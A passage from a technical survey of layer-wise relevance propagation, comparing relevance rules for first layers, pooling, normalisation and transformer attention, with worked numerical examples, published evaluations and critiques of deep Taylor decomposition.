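Hidden activations after a ReLU are zero or positive, and zero means that the neuron did not respond. Pixels can be negative after preprocessing, and a pixel value of zero may stand for any shade. The gamma and z-plus rules, like LRP-0, still give zero-valued pixels no relevance. Three further rules, meant for the first layer, avoid this problem.

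The w-squared rule ignores the pixel's value and divides relevance by the squares of the weights:

Rᵢ←ₖ = wᵢₖ² / Σₕ wₕₖ² · Rₖ

The flat rule ignores the weights as well. Each neuron gives the same share to each of its n inputs:

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ / n

In a convolutional layer, the flat rule spreads a neuron's relevance evenly over its patch, which smooths the map and removes any detail smaller than the patch. A first-layer neuron that receives 3 × 3 pixels in three colours gives each of the 27 values the same share of its relevance, even if an attacker changed only one of them.

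The z-B rule, or box rule, makes use of the fact that pixel values have a lower bound l and an upper bound u:

Rᵢ←ₖ = (xᵢwᵢₖ − lᵢwᵢₖ⁺ − uᵢwᵢₖ⁻) / Σₕ (xₕwₕₖ − lₕwₕₖ⁺ − uₕwₕₖ⁻) · Rₖ

Here w⁻ is the negative part of the weight. The numerator measures how far the pixel is from the value that would activate the neuron least, which is the lower bound for a positive weight and the upper bound for a negative weight. The numerator is never negative, so a black pixel can have positive relevance if the neuron responds to darkness. The rule requires the bounds after preprocessing, and these bounds may differ between colour channels.

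Suppose the pixels of the example network can range from 0 to 2. For h₁, the numerators are 3.3 for pixel 1, 2.0 for pixel 2 and (1.0 − 2) × (−4) = 4.0 for pixel 3. Pixel 3 gets the largest share of h₁'s relevance because it could have been much brighter, which would have switched the neuron off.

### One prediction under eight rules

The table shows the maps for class A. The w-squared, flat and z-B rows each use the named rule between the pixels and the hidden neurons, and LRP-0 between the hidden neurons and the output.

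| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP-0 | 14.30 | 12.00 | −20.00 | 6.30 |
| Epsilon (0.1 in both layers) | 13.05 | 10.94 | −18.24 | 5.75 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 6.89 | 5.71 | −6.30 | 6.30 |
| Gamma (γ = 1) | 5.55 | 4.61 | −3.86 | 6.30 |
| Z-plus | 3.44 | 2.86 | 0 | 6.30 |
| Z-B (range 0 to 2) | 1.96 | 1.62 | 2.72 | 6.30 |
| W-squared | 1.54 | 1.28 | 3.48 | 6.30 |
| Flat | 2.10 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 6.30 |

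A viewer of the LRP-0 or epsilon map would conclude that pixel 3 counts strongly against A and that the network chose A despite it. In the alpha-beta map, pixel 3 counts against A slightly less than pixel 1 counts for it. In the gamma map, pixel 3 counts against A less than either of the other pixels counts for it, so the decision looks fairly secure. The z-plus map suggests that pixel 3 played no part, although setting it to zero would raise the score by 20. In the z-B and w-squared maps, pixel 3 appears to be the main reason for choosing A.

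The z-B reading is defensible because pixel 3, at its maximum of 2, would have switched off both hidden neurons. The w-squared reading is harder to defend because the rule divides a neuron's relevance without regard to pixel brightness. In a network this small, the flat map does not show which pixel mattered. Every rule except the flat rule gives pixel 1 about a fifth more relevance than pixel 2.

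These differences affect what a map can show when an input changes. If pixel 3 rises from 1.0 to 1.2, A's score drops from 6.3 to 2.3. Under LRP-0, the relevance of pixel 3 goes from −20 to −24 and the other two stay the same, so the map shows which pixel changed. Under z-plus, the relevance of pixel 3 remains zero and the other two fall. After division by the largest value, the map goes from 1, 0.83 and 0 to 1, 0.81 and 0, a difference too small to see on a heatmap.

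### Pooling layers

Average pooling is a linear layer with equal weights, so LRP-0 divides relevance in proportion to the activations. If a block holds activations of 4, 2, 1 and 1 and its average has a relevance of 8, the four neurons receive 4, 2, 1 and 1. The activations here are normally positive, so the gamma and z-plus rules give the same result.

For max pooling, the usual rule sends all relevance to the neuron with the largest activation, so the neurons in the same block would receive 8, 0, 0 and 0. Nyiri and Gibaru treat this as a convolution whose weight is 1 at the position of the maximum and 0 elsewhere, with the positions recomputed for every image. The rule follows the layer's forward computation and agrees with the gradient. Unlike with average pooling, a tiny perturbation can move a whole block's relevance to a neighbouring neuron if the two largest activations are close and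 the smaller one overtakes the other.

### Normalisation layers

Local renormalisation, a layer type in older image networks, divides a neuron's activation by a term that grows with the activations around it:

yₖ = xₖ / (1 + b Σᵢ xᵢ²)ᶜ

Strong neighbours therefore suppress a neuron, and the layer doesn't have the form of a weighted sum that the standard rules require. The simplest treatment regards the divisor as a constant and gives all relevance to neuron k. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, instead approximate the layer with a first-order Taylor expansion. This gives neuron k the value it would have had without neighbours, and each neighbour j a negative term:

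yₖ ≈ xₖ / (1 + bxₖ²)ᶜ − 2bc Σⱼ xₖxⱼ² / (1 + b Σᵢ xᵢ²)ᶜ⁺¹

Suppose b and c are both 1, and neuron k and a single neighbour both have an activation of 1. The first term is 0.5 and the neighbour's term is about −0.22. Scaling the two terms to add up to 1 gives neuron k a share of 1.8 and its neighbour a share of −0.8. The approximation is not exact, since the unscaled terms add up to 0.28 and the true output is 0.33.

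Binder and colleagues tested both treatments by replacing pixels with random colours, starting with the most relevant, and recording how the score fell. They summarised each curve by the area under it, where a smaller area means that the map ranked the important pixels higher. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the Taylor treatment reduced the area from 37.1 to 35.5 with the epsilon rule and from 56.1 to 53.8 with the alpha-beta rule. On ImageNet and MIT Places, a set of scene photographs, it helped considerably with ε = 0.01 or 1, increased the area with ε = 100, and made little difference with the alpha-beta rule.

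Batch normalisation, which is much more common in newer networks, is easier. During training it rescales a neuron's summed input according to the statistics of the current batch of images, but afterwards its mean μ, spread σ, scale g and shift s are all fixed. It is then a linear operation, and a convolution followed by batch normalisation equals a single convolution with the weights and bias

w′ = g · w / σ and b′ = g · (b − μ) / σ + s

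This folding leaves the network's output unchanged but may change its relevance map. Suppose a convolution sums contributions of 4 and −6 to give −2, and batch normalisation adds 5 to produce 3. If the normalisation is a separate layer, z-plus gives the −2 no relevance because it is a negative contribution, so the inputs below get none through this neuron. After folding, the neuron has contributions of 4 and −6 and a bias of 5, and z-plus assigns relevance to the input that contributed 4. LRP-0 gives the same map either way, provided the denominators include the biases, because the gradient doesn't depend on how the network is divided into layers.

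*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tests attribution methods on images where the relevant objects are known. In some runs it merges the batch normalisation and convolutional layers before applying LRP, and in the others it keeps them separate and applies the same rule to both. Two studies can report the same rule for the same network and still produce different heatmaps, because they handle batch normalisation differently.

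### Composites

A composite uses different rules in different parts of the network because each rule's weakness matters more in some layers than in others. Near the output, neurons help to separate classes, so the explanation needs to keep negative relevance, which the epsilon rule does and z-plus does not. The convolutional layers below have many more neurons, and the opposing relevances of LRP-0 accumulate there as noise. According to Nyiri and Gibaru, Montavon and colleagues' 2019 overview advises using the smoothest rule in the lowest layers because they are closest to the map that people will look at. The first layer has its own rule because its inputs are pixels rather than activations.

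*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), an evaluation for geoscience, describes the composite that Kohlbrenner and colleagues proposed as best practice in 2020. This composite uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers and alpha-beta in the convolutional layers, and one variant adds the flat rule at the bottom of the network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies the same pattern to microscope images of tissue, with ε = 1 in the classification layer.

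The software package iNNvestigate offers such recipes as presets. According to Mayor-Torres and colleagues, preset B combines epsilon in the dense (fully connected) layers with α = 2 and β = 1 in the convolutions, while preset A sets α = 1 and β = 0. They used preset B to explain a network that uses brain recordings from 88 people to recognise which emotion each person was seeing in a photographed face. They also tried preset A but left it out because its results were "less significant". This reason is questionable because a more significant map is not necessarily more faithful.

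| Composite | Near the output | Convolutional layers | First layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kohlbrenner and colleagues | LRP-0 | Alpha-beta | Same, or flat |
| Preset A | Epsilon | Alpha 1, beta 0 | Same, or flat |
| Preset B | Epsilon | Alpha 2, beta 1 | Same, or flat |
| *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* | Epsilon | Gamma | Z-B |
| *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* | Epsilon | Alpha 1, beta 0 | Same, or z-B, w-squared or flat |

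A composite still has parameters to set. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* varied γ in a composite with epsilon in the fully connected layers, gamma in the convolutions and z-B at the bottom. Its GridPG test arranges images of different classes in a grid and measures how much of the positive relevance for a class falls on the image of that class. Localisation was high for larger values of γ, up to infinite γ, which is equivalent to z-plus. The paper adds that the balance of positive and negative relevance at the pixels then depends largely on the relevances at the final layer. This fits the formulas, since z-plus never changes the sign of the relevance it passes down. With such a composite, the top few layers determine whether a region counts for or against the class, and the convolutions determine only where the relevance goes.

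### Recent proposals and comparisons

Nyiri and Gibaru's relative LRP (2025) is meant to replace composites and their parameters with one rule. It drops the denominator. Apart from constant factors, the message is

Rᵢ←ₖ = aᵢwᵢₖ · Rₖ

The rule never divides by a small number, and a barely active neuron has little influence. In the example, the pixel values become 18.15, 15.0 and −25.2. Dividing them by the largest absolute value gives a map of 0.72, 0.60 and −1, almost identical to LRP-0's. Nyiri and Gibaru say that relevance is conserved up to a factor, but the factor varies between neurons, with h₁ passing on 1.3 times its relevance and h₂ 1.2 times. The rule in effect multiplies by each neuron's activation once more than LRP-0 does, so the two maps should differ more in deeper networks with a wider spread of activations.

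The inventors of relative LRP tested it by keeping only the most relevant inputs of an image, setting the rest to zero, and checking whether the network still recognised the image. With 15% of the inputs, a network for telling cats from dogs classified 81% of the test images correctly under relative LRP and 62% under the best of the other rules. The other rules were each applied throughout the network, although composites had been standard for years. A separate check measured what share of the top pixels lay on the object. In the displayed example, on VGG16, the share was 87% for relative LRP and 35% for alpha-beta. Alpha and beta were both 0.5, a setting that credits evidence against the class.

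They also report that the epsilon rule caused numerical overflow on ResNet50, a deep ImageNet classifier, unless ε was greater than 1. Gradient times input doesn't normally overflow on such a network. The overflow may occur because their formulas leave the bias out of the denominator, so a neuron that is active because of its bias can have a denominator near zero. Koenen and Wright include the bias but still warn that relevances may grow to the limits of floating-point numbers in very deep models, because large positive and negative contributions can cancel in one layer after another.

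The epsilon rule's ranking depends on the test. It came last in Nyiri and Gibaru's experiments on ImageNet classes, where VGG16 and VGG19 recognised about 2.5% of the images with a quarter of the pixels left. Binder and colleagues had found the opposite order using the Taylor treatment on ImageNet and MIT Places. In their tests, ε = 1 gave the best maps, followed by ε = 0.01 and ε = 100, then β = 1, and finally z-plus.

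The two experiments test different properties of a map. Binder and colleagues removed the most relevant pixels, and replacing scattered pixels with random colours can make an image unrecognisable to a network while most of the object remains. Nyiri and Gibaru kept the most relevant pixels, and scattered pixels on a black background are hard for a network to recognise. A grainy map such as epsilon's would therefore tend to do well in the removal test and badly in the other. The removal test may also favour epsilon because epsilon's map is close to gradient times input, and the gradient identifies the pixels to which the score is most sensitive.

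Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, avoid this difficulty by building data where the right answer is known. Their networks classify small graphs of 8 to 12 nodes, a simplified model of interacting genes. In three of the tasks, the class depends on a group of nodes: a hub with its neighbours, a connected module or a chain. In these tasks, the epsilon and gamma rules always ranked a correct node first and put about 93% to 98% of the relevance on the correct nodes. The alpha-beta and z-plus rules ranked a correct node first in 60% to 64% of cases and put 55% to 67% of the relevance on the correct nodes. The networks classified all test graphs correctly, so classification errors cannot explain the gap.

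In the fourth task, the class depended on a single node, and every rule did poorly. The correct node ranked first in only 27% to 33% of cases and received 17% to 23% of the relevance. The networks were only about 80% accurate on this task, so they may have caused some of the failures, rather than the rules. But elsewhere in the same paper, a network solved the single-node task perfectly and the epsilon rule ranked the correct node first 70% of the time, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the trained network.

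It is uncertain how far this ranking applies to photographs. The graphs are tiny, and their node features can be negative, which may put z-plus at a disadvantage it would not have with the non-negative ReLU activations of an image network. Still, the single-node task is the most similar of the four to a one-pixel attack, and no rule handled it reliably.

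## Rules for attention and other later layer types

The propagation rules for ReLU networks assume that a neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Transformers contain layers that do not have this form. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often of 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Its attention layers then combine information from different tokens. Each token supplies a query q, a key k and a value v, all computed by ordinary weighted sums. For one query, the layer computes

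mᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d (the match score of token i, where d is the length of a key)

(s₁, …, sₙ) = softmax(m₁, …, mₙ) (the attention weights)

o = Σᵢ sᵢvᵢ (the output)

Tokens whose keys match the query therefore contribute most to the output.

### Why the earlier rules fail

In a ReLU network without biases, doubling all the inputs doubles the score, which is why gradient times input, and hence LRP-0, adds up to the score. Attention multiplies two computed quantities, sᵢ and vᵢ, so doubling both quadruples their product. Gradient times input then assigns a total of twice the output. For example, in 3 × 4 = 12, each factor receives 12. The softmax is also not a weighted sum, since it gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N even when all match scores are zero, and no input can be credited for that weight.

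Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, with a small constant ε under the root:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean) / √(variance + ε)

Doubling the inputs to layer normalization leaves its output almost unchanged, so gradient times input sums to almost zero. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) prove that the layer keeps a fraction 1 − variance / (variance + ε) of the relevance that reaches it, which is about a millionth when the variance is 1 and ε is 10⁻⁶. They also show that in attention, gradient times input gains or loses relevance by an amount that depends on how the match scores covary with the tokens. On a transformer for handwritten digits, the totals of the gradient-times-input maps were almost anticorrelated with the output scores they were supposed to explain.

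### Attention weights as constants

Ali and colleagues avoid the problem by freezing the awkward quantities. Once an image has passed through the network, its attention weights are known numbers, so they can stand in for fixed weights. LRP-0 then applies:

R(vᵢ) = (sᵢvᵢ / Σₕ sₕvₕ) · R(o)

One method treats the attention weights as constants, so queries and keys receive no relevance. It also treats the divisor in LayerNorm as a constant, which leaves only the subtraction of a mean, and that is a weighted sum. In software, the method can be implemented by excluding the attention weights and divisors from the gradient calculation and then computing gradient times input. Later papers call it CP-LRP, for conservative propagation.

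To test the new rules, Ali and colleagues started from an empty input, added the most relevant parts first and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the area under this curve was 0.847 for gradient times input and 0.908 for the new rules. Most of the improvement came from the LayerNorm rule, which reached 0.907 alone, compared with 0.855 for the attention rule alone. On longer reviews from IMDB, the attention rule alone lowered the area slightly, from 0.920 to 0.911.

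Transformers also tend to use smooth activation functions such as GELU instead of ReLU, and relevance again passes through them unchanged. Arras and colleagues point out that early implementations for transformers left this step out and used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks.

### Relevance through the softmax

CP-LRP shows which values an attention layer passed on, but not why it attended to those tokens. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, also send relevance to the queries and keys. They derive their rules by Taylor expansion, which replaces a non-linear step with a linear approximation. For a product, the attention weight and the value get equal shares:

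R(sᵢ) = R(vᵢ) = (sᵢvᵢ / 2o) · R(o)

Values are usually lists of numbers, in which case R(sᵢ) is the sum over all of them.

For the softmax, the expansion uses the derivative of weight sₕ with respect to match score mᵢ. This is sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) if h and i are the same token and −sₕsᵢ if they are not. Multiplying each derivative by mᵢR(sₕ) / sₕ and adding up over h gives

R(mᵢ) = mᵢ · (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ · Σₕ R(sₕ))

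Half of the match score's relevance then goes to the query and half to the key. Achtibat and colleagues expand LayerNorm around zero, which leads them to hold the divisor constant, as Ali and colleagues do.

The softmax rule does not conserve relevance, because its linear approximation leaves a constant term that absorbs relevance as a bias does. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by arguing that the inputs should not receive all the relevance, since a softmax produces non-zero weights even when its inputs are zero.

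### One attention product under both rules

Suppose a query of 1 meets two tokens with keys of 1.1 and 0 and values of 2 and 6. With d = 1, the match scores are 1.1 and 0, and the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The output is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3. If its relevance is also 3, the two methods distribute it as follows:

| Quantity | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of token 1 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
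| Value of token 2 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Match score of token 1 | 0 | −0.41 |
| Match score of token 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 3.00 | 1.09 |

AttnLRP first assigns a relevance of 0.75 to each of the two attention weights, for a total of 1.5. The match score of token 1 then receives 1.1 × (0.75 − 0.75 × 1.5) = −0.41, which is split equally between the query and the key. This relevance is negative because a higher match score for token 1 would draw attention away from the larger value. Token 2's match score is zero, so it receives no relevance.

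*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) compared the AttnLRP softmax rule with CP-LRP on real networks and found that AttnLRP retained 29% of the relevance, while CP-LRP retained 82%. The AttnLRP rule was still better at locating the object on ViT-B, a standard vision transformer.

Adding the same constant to both match scores also changes the split, even though it has no effect on the output. Adding 1 leaves the attention weights at 0.75 and 0.25, but changes the relevances of the match scores from −0.41 and 0 to −0.79 and 0.38. Their sum stays the same.

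### How much the softmax rule helps

Achtibat and colleagues scored heatmaps by removing parts of an input in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and measuring the area between the two resulting curves. On ViT-B-16, an ImageNet classifier, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and the original CP-LRP scored 2.53. But AttnLRP also used the gamma rule in the linear layers, and CP-LRP scored 6.06 with the same rule. For this classifier, using gamma instead of epsilon mattered far more than how each method handled attention.

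The language models showed a larger difference. On next-word prediction with LLaMa 2-7b, AttnLRP scored 10.93 and CP-LRP scored 7.85. When Mixtral 8x7b answered questions about a text, the most relevant token was in the correct answer in 96% of cases under AttnLRP and 50% under CP-LRP. Mixtral has an additional softmax that routes tokens to specialised subnetworks, and feed-forward layers that multiply computed quantities together. Achtibat and colleagues think these extra non-linear steps explain the gap.

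### Comparison with leave-one-out

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) judges LRP by a different standard, its agreement with leave-one-out scores. A feature's leave-one-out score is the output for the full input minus the output without that feature. Computing these scores requires a separate run of the network for every feature, so approximating them in a single backward pass would save a lot of computation.

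Their first objection is to the rule for products. The product of 2, 3 and 4 is 24 however it is bracketed. If a network computes (2 × 3) × 4, equal splitting gives the factors relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. The leave-one-out scores are 24 each in both cases, because setting any factor to zero removes the whole product. (They add up to 72, so no map that conserves relevance could match them exactly.)

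To see whether this matters in a trained network, You and colleagues built two attention networks with the same weights and no softmax. The networks differed only in the order in which they multiplied the queries, keys and values, so they computed the same function. They classified digits shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels with 85% accuracy. Their AttnLRP maps had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients on the way from a blank input to the actual one, gave identical maps for both networks. These maps had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so consistency between equivalent networks evidently doesn't guarantee agreement with leave-one-out.

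The main experiment compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP on BERT, a 12-layer language model, after training on film reviews. You and colleagues masked one token at a time and correlated the change in the score with the relevances:

| Data | Measure | AttnLRP | CP-LRP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST | Correlation with leave-one-out | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| SST | Removal test | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| IMDB | Correlation with leave-one-out | 0.25 | 0.26 |
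| IMDB | Removal test | 6.36 | 6.75 |

They attribute the problem to the softmax rule. A linear approximation at the current match scores may poorly predict what happens when a token is removed, particularly when the scores are large but similar. They also tried replacing AttnLRP with CP-LRP in only some of the layers. On SST, doing so in layers 7 to 12 gave a correlation of 0.55, slightly better than replacing it in all twelve, and they conclude that the softmax rule is most harmful in the middle and later layers.

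The case against the softmax rule is weaker than the SST figures suggest. CP-LRP omits the softmax step, but it also sends all the relevance to the values instead of half, so the comparison changes two things at once. On IMDB the overall gain was only 0.01, which You and colleagues attributed to longer reviews with more correlated words. Switching layers 11 and 12 to CP-LRP on IMDB lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, while switching the first seven raised it to 0.30. The two-token example doesn't favor CP-LRP either. Removing token 1 raises the output from 3 to 6, and removing token 2 lowers it to 2, so the leave-one-out scores are −3 and 1. CP-LRP gives each token 1.5. AttnLRP gives them 0.54 and 0.75, counting each token's value and key, which at least puts them in the right order.

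### Rules for elementary operations

Most LRP software needs new code for each new architecture. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, avoid this with DynamicLRP, which attaches rules to elementary operations such as addition, multiplication and reshaping. Deep-learning software already records these operations in a computation graph to calculate gradients, and DynamicLRP follows the same graph backwards.

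The graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. The gradient of a + b is 1 for both terms, so the software does not keep a and b, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the graph until it reaches an operation whose output is available. It uses that output to recompute a and b, divides the relevance, and passes the shares down the path it has already covered.

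DynamicLRP's rules for 47 operations covered 31,440 of the 31,465 nodes (99.92%) in the graphs of 15 models. The models included image classifiers, language models, speech recognisers and Mamba, which uses a recurrence instead of attention. Of the 25 nodes not covered, 24 were a variant of the split operation in Mamba. But coverage only means that a rule exists for an operation. Lee and Millan Arias's rule for addition splits relevance among the terms in proportion to their absolute values, so a term that lowered the sum gets a share with the same sign as one that raised it. Bach and colleagues' counterexample has the same flaw.

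Lee and Millan Arias tested the accuracy of relevance maps on SQuAD v2, where a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. The most relevant token fell within the model's own answer 97.47% of the time for RoBERTa-large and 98.64% for Flan-T5-large. It fell within the labelled answer 93.70% and 95.06% of the time, respectively. Comparison with the model's own answer is the better test of an explanation, because a faithful map should reflect that answer even when it is wrong.

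For images, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 in a removal test on VGG16, and Zennit, an established LRP package, scored 1.69. On ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP tied with AttnLRP at 1.46. DynamicLRP skipped the softmax in that run, as CP-LRP does, so the tie is further evidence that the softmax rule makes little difference on this network. The ViT run also used γ = 130 in the convolution and 0.001 in the linear layers, whereas Nishankar and colleagues set γ to 0.25 for most networks. Achtibat and colleagues call tuning γ crucial for vision transformers. One reason may be that the gamma rule assumes activations are not negative, but LayerNorm outputs can be.

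### Newer vision transformers

Many newer vision transformers restrict attention to small windows, merge neighbouring tokens or replace the softmax. Nishankar and colleagues sort the operations in these networks into four types, each with its own rule. Weighted sums use the gamma rule. The rule for products treats one factor as a constant, as in CP-LRP. The rule for normalisations and gates treats the divisor or gate as a constant. Operations that only rearrange numbers pass relevance through unchanged. These rules cover any architecture built from the four types, but Mamba-style recurrences would need a fifth rule.

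They found that extending AttnLRP to such networks without suitable rules could reduce the relevance to exactly zero in the deeper layers or inflate it several times. The heatmaps still looked reasonable, because a map that sums to zero can still peak on the object. Omitting the rule for a single normalisation layer is enough to cause the collapse to zero, and the software reports no error. Their program therefore checks every normalisation layer and stops if one lacks its rule.

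A common test of such maps, the Pointing Game, checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. On EfficientViT, which has no softmax, HiLRP passed for 97% of images, compared with 55% for the competing class-activation maps. But Nishankar and colleagues warn that a central blob, identical for every image, does extremely well on photographs with large, central objects. They prefer to judge maps by conservation and by agreement with Shapley values, which average a region's effect over many combinations of other regions. Conservation favours HiLRP, whose rules are designed to satisfy it.

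### What an attack on attention would look like

These experiments tested the maps on ordinary inputs, or on inputs with parts removed or masked, and none used adversarially perturbed images. Their scores are therefore not evidence that a transformer's relevance map would reveal an attack. The formulas do suggest one way the choice of rule could matter.

If an attacker alters the token that supplies the query in the two-token example, and the query changes from 1 to −1, the match scores become −1.1 and 0. The attention weights swap to 0.25 and 0.75, and the output rises from 3 to 5. Under CP-LRP, the relevances of the two values go from 1.5 and 1.5 to 0.5 and 4.5. The map changes at two tokens the attacker did not alter, while the query's relevance stays at zero. Under AttnLRP, the query's relevance goes from −0.21 to 0.21, so the altered token does receive some relevance, but little compared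 with the 2.25 now assigned to the second value. In a full transformer, the altered token would also have its own value and a direct connection to the next layer, and either could carry relevance back to it under both methods.

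## The view that the map accounts for the prediction

Supporters of layer-wise relevance propagation hold that the heatmap of an ordinary image accounts for the prediction. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, stress that a heatmap represents the classifier's view, and that a random classifier would produce random heatmaps. Supporters don't expect the heatmap to predict what happens when the image changes, a task that Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, assign to gradients. The case for this view rests partly on derivations of the propagation rules from more general principles and partly on experiments.

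### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues' constraints allow many rules, and the choice among them was at first mainly heuristic. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) set out to derive the rules instead. They require a map to be conservative and to have no negative values. An image with a score of zero then gets an empty map, rather than one where positive and negative relevance cancel. But they acknowledge that spreading the score evenly over all the pixels would satisfy both requirements.

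They therefore compare the image x with a root point x̃, an input for which the score is zero. A first-order Taylor expansion around the root gives

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ at x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

Since f(x̃) is zero, each term of the sum can serve as the relevance of its pixel. A good root x̃ removes what the network detected and changes as little else as possible. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a building, using the same picture with the building blurred as the root. Only the building differs between the two, so the trees and sky get no relevance.

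Such a root is hard to find for a whole network. The search is slow, and it may fail because the problem isn't convex. The nearest root may also be useless as a comparison, because an adversarial perturbation can bring the score down with a change too faint to see. The map would then show that faint pattern instead of the building. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) lists this among the published reasons for not expanding the whole network at once. Deep Taylor decomposition instead expands one neuron at a time, so the roots can be written as formulas.

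In the example network, class A's score is 3h₁ + 2h₂ = 6.3. Activations can't be negative after a ReLU, so the only root in the hidden layer is h₁ = h₂ = 0. Expanding around it gives the hidden neurons relevances of 3.9 and 2.4. The relevance of h₁ is always three times its activation, so we can decompose the activation of 1.3 and multiply the result by 3.

The roots of h₁ are all the points where 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 4x₃ = 0, which form a plane. To select one, start at the image and move along some direction v until the activation reaches zero:

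x̃ = x − (h₁ / (w · v)) · v

Here w is the list of weights, (3, 2, −4). Pixel i then contributes

wᵢvᵢ / (w · v) · h₁

The z-plus rule comes from a direction v that keeps the values of pixels with positive weights and sets the others to zero. In the example, v = (1.1, 1.0, 0) and w · v = 3.3 + 2.0 = 5.3. The step is 1.3 / 5.3, or about 0.245, so pixels 1 and 2 lose 24.5% of their value and pixel 3 stays the same, which gives a root of (0.83, 0.75, 1.0). The changes in pixels 1 and 2 are 0.270 and 0.245, so the contributions are 3 × 0.270 = 0.81, 2 × 0.245 = 0.49 and 0, which sum to 1.3. Multiplying them by 3 and adding the shares from h₂ gives the z-plus map for class A, which is (3.44, 2.86, 0).

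Z-plus gives no relevance to pixel 3 because the root used in the derivation leaves that pixel unchanged. The derivation also explains why the rule suits hidden layers, since reducing positive activations by a fraction never makes them negative. But Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that a positive map is based on the assumption that the model contains no contradictory evidence. That assumption is false in the example, because pixel 3 lowers both hidden activations by 4.

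Deeper networks need one more approximation. The relevance of a hidden neuron is its activation times a factor, which is exactly 3 for h₁. With more layers above, the factor depends on other activations and changes with the image. Deep Taylor decomposition treats it as a positive constant, so that the formulas for a single neuron can be applied layer after layer without searching for roots. Montavon and colleagues found that the resulting rules resemble the epsilon and alpha-beta rules, with particular values for parameters that earlier work had set by trial and error.

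### Objections to the choice of root

Sixt and Landgraf object that the theory gives no principled way to choose a root. The table shows five roots of h₁, each of which divides the activation of 1.3 differently:

| Root point | Contributions of x₁, x₂, x₃ | Corresponding rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0, 0) | 3.3, 2.0, −4.0 | LRP-0 |
| (0.83, 0.75, 1.0) | 0.81, 0.49, 0 | Z-plus |
| (0.97, 0.91, 1.18) | 0.40, 0.18, 0.72 | W-squared |
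| (0.67, 1.0, 1.0) | 1.3, 0, 0 | None |
| (1.1, 1.0, 1.325) | 0, 0, 1.3 | None |

Any three numbers that add up to 1.3 have a root that produces them. Montavon and colleagues wanted roots close to the input, and the closest is the w-squared root, which makes pixel 3 the main reason for the activation. They choose a rule based on the range of values the inputs can take, but many roots are still possible. Sixt and Landgraf contrast this with Shapley values, which are the only values that satisfy a certain set of four axioms; deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable result.

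They also prove that the theory has problems whether or not the roots depend on the input. If each layer's root stays fixed when the input changes slightly, the whole procedure reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and its root. With a root of zero, the result is gradient times input, the kind of map the theory was supposed to improve on.

If the roots do move with the input, this affects the relevance in the layers below. For example, if the root for h₁ in the output layer is fixed at 0, the relevance of h₁ is 3h₁, and its derivative of 3 determines what the pixels receive. If the root instead always lies 1.3 below the current activation, it is still 0 for this image and h₁ still has a relevance of 3.9. But the relevance no longer changes with h₁, so its derivative is zero and the pixels receive nothing. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of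 moving roots could justify almost any explanation.

Another objection is that the root may be too far from the input. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only within a linear region, a set of inputs over which the gradient stays the same. Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding layer by layer doesn't enlarge the region from which a root may come. They also checked the roots that the usual rules imply, using 1,000 random inputs to an untrained network with three layers of ten neurons. None of the rules they tested kept all its roots in the same linear region as the input. For the gamma rule with γ = 1, only 38.7% of the roots had the same gradient as the input. About 14% gave exactly the same output as the input, so the difference between the two points could not explain the output.

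The example network fails this check too. At the root (0.83, 0.75, 1.0), the summed input of h₂ is about −0.08, so h₂ has switched off and the gradient of A is different. Yet the decomposition of h₁ is still exact, because h₁ is linear all the way to its root. In a network with a single hidden layer, a failed check therefore doesn't prove that the contributions are wrong. In a deeper network it is more serious, because the factor assumed to be constant may change on the way to the root, and nothing limits the resulting error.

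These objections weaken the theory as a guarantee more than they discredit any particular map. Researchers can avoid tailoring each map to the result they want by choosing a rule before looking at the images, but they can't cite deep Taylor decomposition as proof that the rule is correct. Yet Sixt and Landgraf quote reviews that present LRP as trustworthy because of this theory.

### Relevance as a flow

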